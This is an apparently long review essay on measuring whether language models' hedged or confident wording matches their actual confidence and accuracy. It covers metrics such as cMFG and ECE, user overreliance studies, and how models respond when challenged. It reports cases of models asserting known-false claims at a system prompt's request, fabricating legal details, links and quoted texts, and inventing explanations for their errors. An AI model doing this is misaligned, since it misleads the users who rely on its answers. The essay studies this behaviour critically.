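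In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues defend using confidence anyway, partly because models struggle to tell their correct answers from their errors. They also make an argument about honesty, imagining a model trained on conspiracy channels that has become very confident of something false. To match its accuracy, the model would have to write "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent its confidence.

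The argument about honesty is less convincing from the reader's side, since a reader of the conspiracy theory is worse off if the model states it without hedging. Measuring the gap against both confidence and accuracy avoids having to choose between them and helps locate the fault. If the wording matches the model's confidence but is more certain than its accuracy justifies, the model has learned something false, and adding hedges won't fix that. If the wording is also more certain than the model's confidence justifies, the model had evidence of its uncertainty but didn't express it.

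### Wording that should not count as a mismatch

People recognise exceptions to congruence, such as a teacher's exam question, and a measurement needs similar rules.

When a model quotes or translates somebody, it claims only that the person said it. A model that translates "The moon is certainly made of cheese" hasn't overclaimed about the moon. If it introduces a quotation with "As she rightly says", it has endorsed the claim, and the researcher should score the endorsement too.

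Fiction is similar. A user who asks for a story about a quack may get a character who swears that his tonic cures everything, but this is not offered or taken as medical information. The exemption should end when the user starts to rely on the answer, for example by asking a "doctor" character what dose to take for a real illness.

The exemption for role-play also shouldn't cover a pretence that the user doesn't know about. Companies that build products on a model can give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that in tests before release, Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when a system prompt asked it to assert claims it knew to be false and it judged the harm to be low. A user who reads such a claim has no reason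 to treat it as role-play, so it should count as an overclaim.

A model tutoring a student may ask "What year did the first Tay Bridge collapse?" even though it would give the same year nearly every time if asked. The question isn't an underclaim because, like a teacher's, it tests the student and doesn't express uncertainty. The researcher should still score the question's presupposition that the bridge collapsed, and the verdict "That's right" when the student answers.

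Some hedges concern the question instead of the answer. The 2024 paper gives the example of a model that is asked when the first Harry Potter film came out and replies, "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001." The premiere date itself isn't hedged. To measure confidence in that date, the researcher should ask again specifically about the premiere, because replies that give another country's release date don't contradict it.

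The researcher should write these rules down before looking at the scores and report how many assertions the rules exclude. Otherwise, the researcher could too easily dismiss an overclaim as a figure of speech after seeing its score.

### Averaging over many answers

To score a whole model, Yona and colleagues first average the faithfulness of its answers. They call this average mean faithful generation, or MFG, and it depends heavily on the model's confidence in its answers. Suppose a model always sounds completely certain, with a decisiveness of 1. If its confidence in an answer is c, the answer's faithfulness is 1 − (1 − c), or c. The model's MFG is therefore its average confidence, which might be 0.95 on easy questions and 0.55 on obscure ones, even though it sounds equally certain on both.

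Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, corrects for this by giving every level of confidence the same weight. The researcher sorts the answers into ten bins, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, averages the faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the ten results:

cMFG = (1/10) Σ (average faithfulness in bin b)

The bins need equal widths. The 2024 paper calls them "equally-sized", which could also mean that each contains the same number of answers, but averaging such bins would give MFG again. The 2026 paper specifies equal widths.

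Because cMFG weights every bin equally, a few unusual answers can have a large effect on it. If 900 of 1,000 answers fall in the top bin and five fall in the bottom one, each of those five counts 180 times as much as an answer in the top bin. Some bins may also be empty, because a model seldom contradicts its usual answer in nearly all its other replies. Researchers who report a cMFG should therefore also report how many answers each bin contained.

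### How a model can score 0.75 without telling the reader anything

When all confidence levels count equally, c is in effect spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that always sounds certain has a faithfulness of c, so its score is the average of c over that range:

cMFG = ∫₀¹ c dc = 1/2

Now take a model that gives every answer the same decisiveness d, whatever its confidence. The average distance between d and c is:

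∫₀¹ |d − c| dc = d²/2 + (1 − d)²/2

Its score is therefore:

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

Setting d to 1 gives 0.5 again. Setting d to 0.5 gives 1 − (0.25 + 0.25)/2, which is 0.75. A model with d at 0.5 would write something like "It's about even whether the bridge collapsed in 1879" for every fact it was asked about. A reader would learn nothing about which answers to check, yet the model would score much higher than one that always sounded certain. It scores higher because a decisiveness of 0.5 can never be more than 0.5 away from the confidence, while a decisiveness of 1 can be a full point away.

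The 2024 paper describes 0.5 as the baseline for a model that always answers decisively or at a random level of decisiveness. A model with random decisiveness scores 0.5 if it picks either 0 or 1 at random. If it picks any level from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the average distance from c is one-third and the score is 0.67. Liu and Cohan and the 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues both describe 0.5 more generally as the score for decisiveness unrelated to confidence, which is inconsistent with the formula above.

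Here are the scores for some imaginary models. The value for "probably" is the average decisiveness that Liu and Cohan's scoring system gave the word.

| How the model words its answers | Decisiveness | cMFG | Correlation with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 1 | 0.50 | Undefined |
| Always "probably" | 0.68 | 0.72 | Undefined |
| Always "about even" | 0.5 | 0.75 | Undefined |
| Any level at random | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
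| Exactly backwards | 1 − c | 0.50 | −1 |
| In the right order, but always fairly certain | 0.8 + 0.2c | 0.60 | 1 |
| Exact match | c | 1 | 1 |

A model whose wording is most certain when its confidence is lowest scores the same as one whose wording is always certain. The model in the second-to-last row words its answers so that they are all in the right order, and a reader used to its style could tell the firm answers from the weak ones. It still scores 0.15 less than the model that describes every answer as having about even odds.

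A report of a cMFG score should therefore include two other numbers. The first is the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which shows whether the model hedges more when it is less confident. The second is the best score a model could get on the same answers, with the same binning, if it were equally decisive on every answer. This baseline is 0.75 only if confidence is evenly spread, and it can change when some bins are empty. The score for a model that always sounds certain can also change. If no answers had a confidence below 0.3, that score would be about 0.65.

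Yona and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that hedging uniformly "provides no signal", but their metric alone doesn't detect it.

### Association, closeness and calibration

Zhang and colleagues divide the comparison into three questions. Association is whether the two scores rise and fall together, as measured by a correlation. Magnitude agreement, as they call it, is whether the scores have similar values. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct.

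A model can do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others. Suppose its confidence is 0.85 for half of its answers and 0.95 for the rest, and its wording always has a decisiveness of 0.90. The two scores are always 0.05 apart, but they have no association because the decisiveness never changes. If only half of the answers are correct, the wording is also badly calibrated.

Suppose three groups of answers have estimated confidences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, while their wording implies confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The two scores are perfectly correlated but far apart. If the model is right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time in these groups, its wording is perfectly calibrated and its estimated confidence is too low.

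The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin. Unlike cMFG, ECE gives more weight to bins with more answers, so it mostly reflects the confidence levels the model uses most often.

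Zhang and colleagues found cases in which the three measures disagreed. On the Ruin Names task, which involves humorous edits of names, models had fairly low accuracy but a high correlation between the confidence they stated and the probability they gave their answers. The researchers suggest that both scores may have depended on how familiar a name looked, even when the model picked the wrong option.

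Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, a wider spread of stated confidence went with a slightly higher correlation between the two scores (a standardised coefficient of 0.19) and a much larger distance between them (0.78). This makes sense because using the whole scale, rather than always answering 9 out of 10, lets a model distinguish between its answers but also allows larger errors in its ratings. These are associations, so they don't show that making a model vary its ratings would improve anything.

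Averages can also make the association look stronger than it is for individual answers. When the researchers averaged both scores within each combination, the correlation between the averages was 0.48, compared with 0.135 for individual questions. A model may express more confidence on an easy task than on a hard one without being able to show which answers within either task are weak, and a user usually needs to know whether a particular answer is reliable.

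Imperfect scores can still be useful for ranking. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks. Choosing the most common answer was 73.1 per cent accurate. Weighting each vote by the model's own rating from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3 per cent. Weighting can help as long as correct answers tend to get higher ratings, even if answers rated 8 aren't correct 80 per cent of the time.

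### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of questions. PopQA contains questions about people and works, many of them obscure, such as who wrote the screenplay for a little-known film. Natural Questions comes from real search queries. The researchers used four prompts: an ordinary one, one instructing the models to be less specific when unsure, one instructing them to hedge when unsure, and the hedging prompt with worked examples.

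With the ordinary prompt, no model expressed any uncertainty, and the cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 that the formula predicts for a model that always sounds certain. The prompt specified a "succinct" answer of at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging, though a one-sentence answer can still include "I think".

The hedging prompts helped some models. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70 on PopQA, but reached only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4's score on PopQA from 0.58 to 0.63 and lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. Decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated in two of the best combinations. The models sometimes hedged when their replies were consistent and answered without hedging when their replies varied.

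Gemini Ultra scores 0.70, slightly lower than the 0.72 that a model would get by putting "probably" in front of every answer, if all ten bins contained answers. Its improvement over the ordinary prompt could therefore come partly from sounding less certain overall. The weak correlation makes this more plausible.

The hedging prompt could also change the answer itself. When a model was asked who sang "Silver Bells" with Blake Shelton on a television show, it first named Gwen Stefani without hedging. With the worked examples in the prompt, it wrote that it was uncertain but that the singer "might have been Xenia". The hedge about Xenia can't meaningfully be compared with the model's confidence in Gwen Stefani, so researchers have to estimate confidence again for each prompt.

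These models are now old, but the reported scores have hardly changed. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that current state-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, almost exactly the range of the 2024 results. They don't list the models or prompts behind this range, or give a constant baseline for it. If confidence was evenly spread, a model that described every answer as about as likely as not would score above even the top of the range. That would be strong evidence that the wording still doesn't match the confidence closely, but it wouldn't show, as a correlation would, whether the hedges carry any information.

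### What developers report about their newest models

Developers' own documents tend to measure something different, such as how often a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and higher than any other Claude model's.

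Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals shows how willing a model is to answer. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions, with 500 right and 100 wrong, and another answers 700, with 550 right and 150 wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives both a score of 400, but a user of the second model will see more errors. How much harm those errors do depends on their wording, which the count leaves out. If the date is wrong, "It was 1878" and "I think it was 1878, but check" both count as the same mistake.

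OpenAI has an internal hallucination benchmark, which tests how often a model makes things up. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the GPT-6 Astra system card how it ran its evaluations. In its announcement, OpenAI also states that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much work the model puts into an answer. Such a maximum would be a poor basis for a stance-status gap, though it may be a fair measure of what the model can do. The two scores have to come from the same setting, because both the wording and the consistency of an answer could change with effort.

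### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings of their own

All of these comparisons assume that a model should use hedges as people do, but a model might use them consistently in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its confidence was about 0.9, the word would mislead a new reader, but someone familiar with the model could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in May 2026 with 13 models and 11 datasets, including trivia, school science and questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

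They told the models to hedge their answers precisely. For each hedge, they then averaged the confidence of the sentences in which a model used it on a given dataset. They call this average the hedge's marker internal confidence. If a model's sentences with "probably" had confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the value for "probably" would be 0.7. They counted the absence of a hedge as a marker too, and included only markers that appeared at least ten times.

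To test whether these values were stable, they used the averages from one set of questions to predict the confidence of sentences in another. On new questions from the same dataset, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On questions from a different dataset, every model's error was larger, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29. A reader who had learned how much confidence a model's wording conveys on one subject could therefore misjudge its confidence on another.

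The values for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how much the subject matters:

| Hedge | SimpleQA (hard facts) | PopQA (obscure people and works) | HaluEval (spotting invented content) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

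This model's average confidence is higher when it answers a science question with "possibly" than when it answers a question about an obscure film with "probably". On SimpleQA, its confidence is slightly higher with "might" than with "probably". For 8 of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value and accuracy across datasets was at least 0.6. A hedge's meaning therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are, and a reader who knew that a subject was difficult for the model could partly adjust for this.

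The order of the hedges may be stable even if their values aren't. Liu and Cohan tested this by ranking each model's markers by confidence on every dataset and averaging the rank correlations between pairs of datasets. Most models did well at first, with correlations of 0.68 or more. Liu and Cohan then removed sentences without a hedge and repeated the calculation.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank correlation, all sentences | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
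|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, rose for Llama 3.3 70B, and stayed almost the same for Qwen3-1.7B. An invented example shows how unhedged sentences can have so much influence. Suppose a model's confidence on one dataset is highest for unhedged sentences, followed by "probably", "might" and "possibly". On another dataset, unhedged sentences still come first, but the three hedges are in reverse order. The rank correlation is +0.2 for all four markers and −1 for the three hedges alone.

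For most of these models, a hedge is therefore a fairly reliable sign of lower confidence, but the choice of hedge is a much less reliable sign of how confident the model is. Readers shouldn't assume that an answer with "probably" reflects more confidence than one with "might".

The two Gemini 3 models had small errors because their markers' values varied so little. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these values was only about 8 per cent of the average, the lowest of any models tested. If every hedge goes with nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but the choice of hedge gives very little information. A constant decisiveness that scores 0.75 has the same problem.

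A model's confidence in an individual answer can be far from the average for the marker it used. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade. Its measured confidence in that answer was 1.00, while its average for "uncertain" on that dataset was 0.35. A model would produce this result if it named Belgrade in every reply and hedged every time.

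GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, and Liu and Cohan's program recorded "often" as an epistemic marker with an average confidence of 0.89. But "often", like "rarely", describes frequency, not certainty. Counting such words as hedges could make a model's use of real hedges look less consistent than it is.

The models were also instructed to hedge, and their answers were at most three sentences long, with extended reasoning off or set to its minimum. They might hedge differently in a long conversation or after working through a problem. Liu and Cohan say that long answers and complex reasoning still need testing.

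## How users respond to confident answers, and what models do when challenged

The harm an overclaim does depends on how the reader takes it. Conversation analysts judge how a person took a remark by what that person says next. *Next-turn proof procedure* (Van Burgsteden, 2023) traces this practice to *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974).

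Suppose a model writes, "The bridge collapsed in 1879." A user who replies "Thanks, now write the caption" treats the model as knowing the date. One who replies "Are you sure?" treats it as possibly wrong, and one who replies "No, it was 1878" claims to know better. These replies are evidence of whether the user accepts the model as an authority, which resampling can't show. But a user who believes the answer may close the window without replying, so experiments make people choose whether to accept it.

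### Relying on an answer or looking it up

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with particular phrases. Nobody relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52 per cent relied on "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 per cent on "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance.

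Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task to compare languages. They first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, using prompts that led them to include an epistemic marker in each answer. Crowdworkers who rated themselves advanced or better in the language sorted GPT-4o's markers into weak, moderate and strong. Classifiers trained on those labels then sorted the Llama models' markers.

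The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. With each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The researchers left Mandarin out of this part because the models produced hardly any weak markers in it.

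| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | People relying on strong wording | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.26% | 66.34% | 7.47% |
| French | 15.97% | 54.54% | 8.71% |
| German | 15.42% | 61.90% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 14.85% | 78.91% | 11.72% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It estimates how often a strongly worded answer will be wrong and the reader will rely on it anyway. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate ranged from 25 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Japanese.

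These are predictions, since the participants never saw a complete answer and the geography questions were not the ones used to measure the models' errors. The estimates also leave out how often a model uses strong wording. GPT-4o used it in 42 per cent of its English answers and 53 per cent of its German ones, which makes the risk per answer about 3 per cent in English and 5 per cent in German. In Japanese, 59 per cent of its markers were weak, so at most 41 per cent were strong and the risk per answer from strong wording was at most 4.8 per cent. By this measure, Japanese may be no riskier than German. However, readers also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which reduced the protection from the extra hedging.

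As Rathi and colleagues point out, models seldom add epistemic markers unless prompted to, and earlier work found that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

### When people can check

In an older experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult other sources. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered half of the questions correctly. It never hedged for one of these groups. For the other two it hedged half of its answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

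First-person hedges made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more likely to answer correctly. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two kinds of hedge work differently, because similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. The hedges seem to have helped because the system was wrong so often, and anything that made people trust it less led them to reject some of its errors. If the system had been right 95 per cent of the time, random hedges would mostly have cast doubt on correct answers.

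### What people can tell from an explanation

Hedges are more useful if they appear on the answers that are less likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's information about its own errors reaches the reader. Their 301 participants in the United States read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

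The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, within the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues found in their review. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. Chance is 0.5, so people beat it by about a third as much as the probabilities did.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Part of this may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers picked so that low and high model confidence were about equally common. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of them right, so someone whose trust in the model came from easier questions would have guessed too high. The AUROC result doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

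A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. People also trusted explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words more than ones of about 30 words, and trusted those more than a bare nine-word statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The long explanations did not help people spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.57 for the bare statements. A decisiveness score would miss the effect of length, since "somewhat sure" followed by a hundred words of reasons can be more persuasive than the same phrase alone.

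Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, participants picked the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 per cent of the time. Hedged wording could make them more careful, but they didn't know enough to find a better answer themselves and, unlike the people in the medical experiment, couldn't look one up.

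### Six ways to object

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversation analysis to distinguish six kinds of challenge from users who doubt a model's answer.

| Challenge | What the user disputes | Example | Used on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| Evidence | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." | All answers |
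| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All answers |
| Established knowledge | Whether it fits the accepted view | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations and advice |
| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
| Accountability | Whether it could do harm | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

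The researchers wrote 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, a third of them asking for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Fourteen models answered, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model then received every suitable challenge to its own answer in mild, medium and strong versions, which produced 32,340 replies. A language model coded each reply in four ways.

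| What the coding records | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| What happens to the claim | Kept 65.0%, softened 18.4%, dropped 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Who has the authority | The model 75%, an outside expert or source about 15%, the user about 10% |
| How the model treats the user | Agrees, praises or apologises 85.1%, neutral 12.6%, pushes back 2.3% |
| What supports the reply | Reasoning 55.9%, a named source 12.0%, otherwise a bare assertion or a general appeal to authority |

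Models therefore often sounded as if they were conceding when they were keeping their original claim. When a user doubted one model's correct statement that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the model replied "You are right!", repeated the year and apologised for the error. About a third of all replies contained an explicit apology, and most of these (58.7 per cent) kept the original claim, not far below the 68.1 per cent of replies without one. Apologies became more common as the challenges got stronger, rising from 22.5 to 42.4 per cent of replies.

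When users challenged advice, models often retreated in a different way, by passing authority to somebody else. They did this in 28.3 per cent of their replies about advice, compared with 5.7 per cent for facts and 3.0 per cent for explanations. The figure was 57.3 per cent for health advice, where a model can easily refer the user to a doctor. One model had suggested painkillers such as ibuprofen for frequent migraines, and after the user objected, it wrote that it was "not authorized to provide medical advice". The objection hadn't changed the model's qualifications, so if it had no right to give the advice afterwards, its first answer was worded with an authority it never had.

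The models varied widely in how often they dropped a claim when challenged. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8 per cent of replies and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. A Qwen model of about the same size as the DeepSeek model dropped its claim in only 1.8 per cent, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The kind of challenge also affected the models differently. When users said a fact was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than its own average, and the DeepSeek model 25 points less often than its own.

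About 96 per cent of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so dropping a factual claim was almost always a mistake. With so few wrong answers, the study provides little evidence about how models defend wrong facts. Explanations and advice have no answer key, and advice made up 45 per cent of the scenarios.

The split between kept and softened claims is also uncertain. Two human coders reached a kappa of only 0.54 on what happened to the claim. Even where they agreed, the language model's coding matched theirs on only 44.9 per cent of replies. That rose to 85.2 per cent when Alnasser and colleagues combined "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced". The finding that models stay with their claim in some form about 83 per cent of the time is therefore more reliable than the finding that they keep it unchanged 65 per cent of the time.

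### Users who already know the answer

Those challenges came from templates, and most gave the model no new information. Real users often object because they know the right answer. For a master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for exchanges in which a user pursued an error over several turns. Erdal found 24 and analysed six closely.

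Users in the thesis challenged the chatbot in four ways. Some corrected it, either flatly or gently, as in "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" about an asteroid's number. Some tested it by asking questions they already knew the answers to. Others suggested an explanation for the error and asked the chatbot to confirm it, as in "did you hallucinate?" The rest complained, including one user who had been given three broken links to a laptop support page.

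A user asked ChatGPT about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case in which a patient won the right to have her respirator disconnected. ChatGPT first described a woman sterilised without her consent, then, in a new conversation, a 17-year-old whose parents refused a blood transfusion. When the user objected that the case was about withdrawing care, ChatGPT apologised, agreed and described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wanted her to die. The user wrote that the woman had made the choice herself. ChatGPT replied "You are correct" but said she had been in a coma, which would have left her unable to choose. Every version sounded certain, but ChatGPT got the case right only after the user pasted in 175 words about it.

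Another user quoted a hymn and told ChatGPT only that its guesses at the title were wrong. ChatGPT apologised and guessed again, naming three wrong hymns in all. When the user supplied the right title, "Babylon is Fallen", ChatGPT replied that the lyrics did not come from that hymn. It had no evidence for abandoning its own guesses or for rejecting the correct answer.

When users asked for explanations, the chatbot gave them. It told the owner of the laptop that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked a link. Erdal calls this "performative accountability". The model responds to a complaint with something that looks like an explanation, but it has no memory of why it gave the earlier answer. Such explanations can change what the user believes about the error. When one user asked whether some broken links were "fake websites you made", the model confessed,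 and the user took the confession as evidence of deceit. That user had begun by telling the model to make up answers it didn't know, so the confession was partly role-play.

Transcripts sometimes lack the user's reaction to the model's last answer. One user followed a link to an ancient Greek text, couldn't find the lines ChatGPT had quoted, and asked for the full passage, apparently as a test. ChatGPT made up the text again, and the user left without replying. Someone reading only the transcript could mistake that silence for acceptance.

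The collection can't show how common any of this is. Erdal found 19 of the 24 conversations by searching for two apologies in a row, so apologetic replies were bound to dominate. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

### Whether ignorance makes models stubborn

Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, tested what happens when a user states a view before the model answers. They gave seven models 2,000 true statements, each in three versions, in which the user claimed to know that the statement was correct, claimed to know that it was incorrect, or didn't know. They counted a model as asserting itself if it gave the same verdict whether the user affirmed or denied the statement.

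Six of the seven models did this more often for statements they had misjudged in the neutral version than for those they had judged correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the reverse. Lee and Chowdhary compare the main result to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know less about a subject are more certain of it. They suggest that models become more rigid when they lack knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that a model could have been as sure of its wrong answers as of its correct ones. Every statement was true, so a model that "didn't know" one had called it false.

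Suppose a model estimates how likely each of 100 true statements is to be true, calls a statement true if the estimate is above 50 per cent, and moves its estimate 20 percentage points towards whatever the user claims. It correctly calls 60 of the statements true, with estimates of 60 per cent for 30 of them and 90 per cent for the other 30. If a user denies these statements, the model reverses its answer on the first 30 and keeps it on the other half. It wrongly calls the remaining 40 statements false, with estimates of 40 per cent for 10 of them and 10 per cent for the other 30. If a user says these statements are true, the model reverses its answer on only the first 10 and keeps it on three-quarters. The model adjusts its estimates in the same way whether it is right or wrong, but it keeps a larger share of its wrong answers because their estimates are, on average, further from 50 per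 cent.

The confidence ratings fit this account. In the neutral version, six of the seven models gave higher average confidence ratings to the statements they held firm on than to those they didn't. For o3-mini, the averages were about 89 and 71 per cent. GPT-4o mini was the exception, with 71 per cent for statements it held firm on and 76 for those it didn't. If models held firm because they were unsure, one would expect most of them to show GPT-4o mini's pattern. The evidence isn't decisive, since these averages mix correct and incorrect verdicts and the models rated their own confidence.

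Another problem is that the counting rule compares only the verdicts from the two versions in which the user takes a side, and ignores the neutral one. A model that called a statement false in the neutral version and true in both of the others would count as asserting itself about something it didn't know, even though it had changed its verdict. This may matter most for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was more accurate whenever the user took a side, even the wrong one.

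Adding false statements would help separate the explanations. If lacking knowledge makes models less likely to change their verdicts, they should defend wrong verdicts more than right ones on both true and false statements. If they are instead more confident when they call something false, they should defend "false" verdicts more, including the correct ones. Researchers would also need to compare right and wrong verdicts with the same initial confidence.

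### What a score for one answer misses

A stance-status gap calculated from one answer assumes that the model would keep that answer if challenged. Suppose two models both write "It collapsed in 1879" with a decisiveness of 0.95, and both give that year in 19 of 20 fresh replies. Neither has a measurable gap. If the user then asks "Are you sure?", one may repeat the date while the other apologises and offers 1878. Resampling didn't reveal this difference because none of the fresh conversations included a challenge. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a model wrongly stated that 9791 was not a prime number, corrected itself when asked whether it was sure, and returned to the wrong answer when asked again.

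Longer conversations give a model more chances to change its position. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, asked three models with web search 15 probing questions on each of 1,180 contentious topics. GPT-4o mini changed its position about nine times per conversation, Llama 4 Maverick between five and six times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about twice. These counts probably include some changes that aren't reversals, because a judge labelled each reply as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear. A model asked first about the benefits of coffee and then about its risks could get two different labels without contradicting itself. The paper's overall "Chameleon Score" is even harder to interpret, because it also penalises models for citing the same sources repeatedly and measures confidence from the judge's wording instead of the model's.

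Counting how often a model keeps its answer when challenged is more informative if right and wrong answers are counted separately. With a single count, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. In this invented example, three models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and a user replies "Are you sure?" to every answer.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Difference |
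|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 points |
| Pliable | 40 of 80 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 points |
| Discriminating | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 70 points |

The user learns almost nothing by challenging either of the first two models. The stubborn model keeps nearly every answer, and the pliable one changes right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Challenging the third model is a useful check, because 72 of the 76 answers it keeps are right.

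"Are you sure?" contains no new evidence, so a model can find a good reason to change its answer only by checking its own work. A fuller test would also include objections with real evidence, such as a passage from a history of the railway, and objections with plausible but false evidence. A model that keeps its answer of 1879 after a bare denial should still change it when given a reliable source that shows it is wrong. The researcher should also score the wording of the second reply, because "I apologise, it was 1879" sounds like a correction but repeats the original claim.

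## Whether fine-tuning widens the gap

Fine-tuning can change how a model words its answers, how firmly it holds them and how often it is right. The stance-status gap may therefore grow or shrink, depending on which of these moves further:

change in gap = change in decisiveness − change in status

Suppose that on a set of history questions, a model's wording has an average decisiveness of 0.70, its average confidence is 0.60, and it answers half the questions correctly. The table shows how four invented kinds of fine-tuning would affect the model.

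| What changes | Decisiveness | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap from confidence | Gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| The wording gets firmer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| The model settles on one answer per question | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Both of these happen | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
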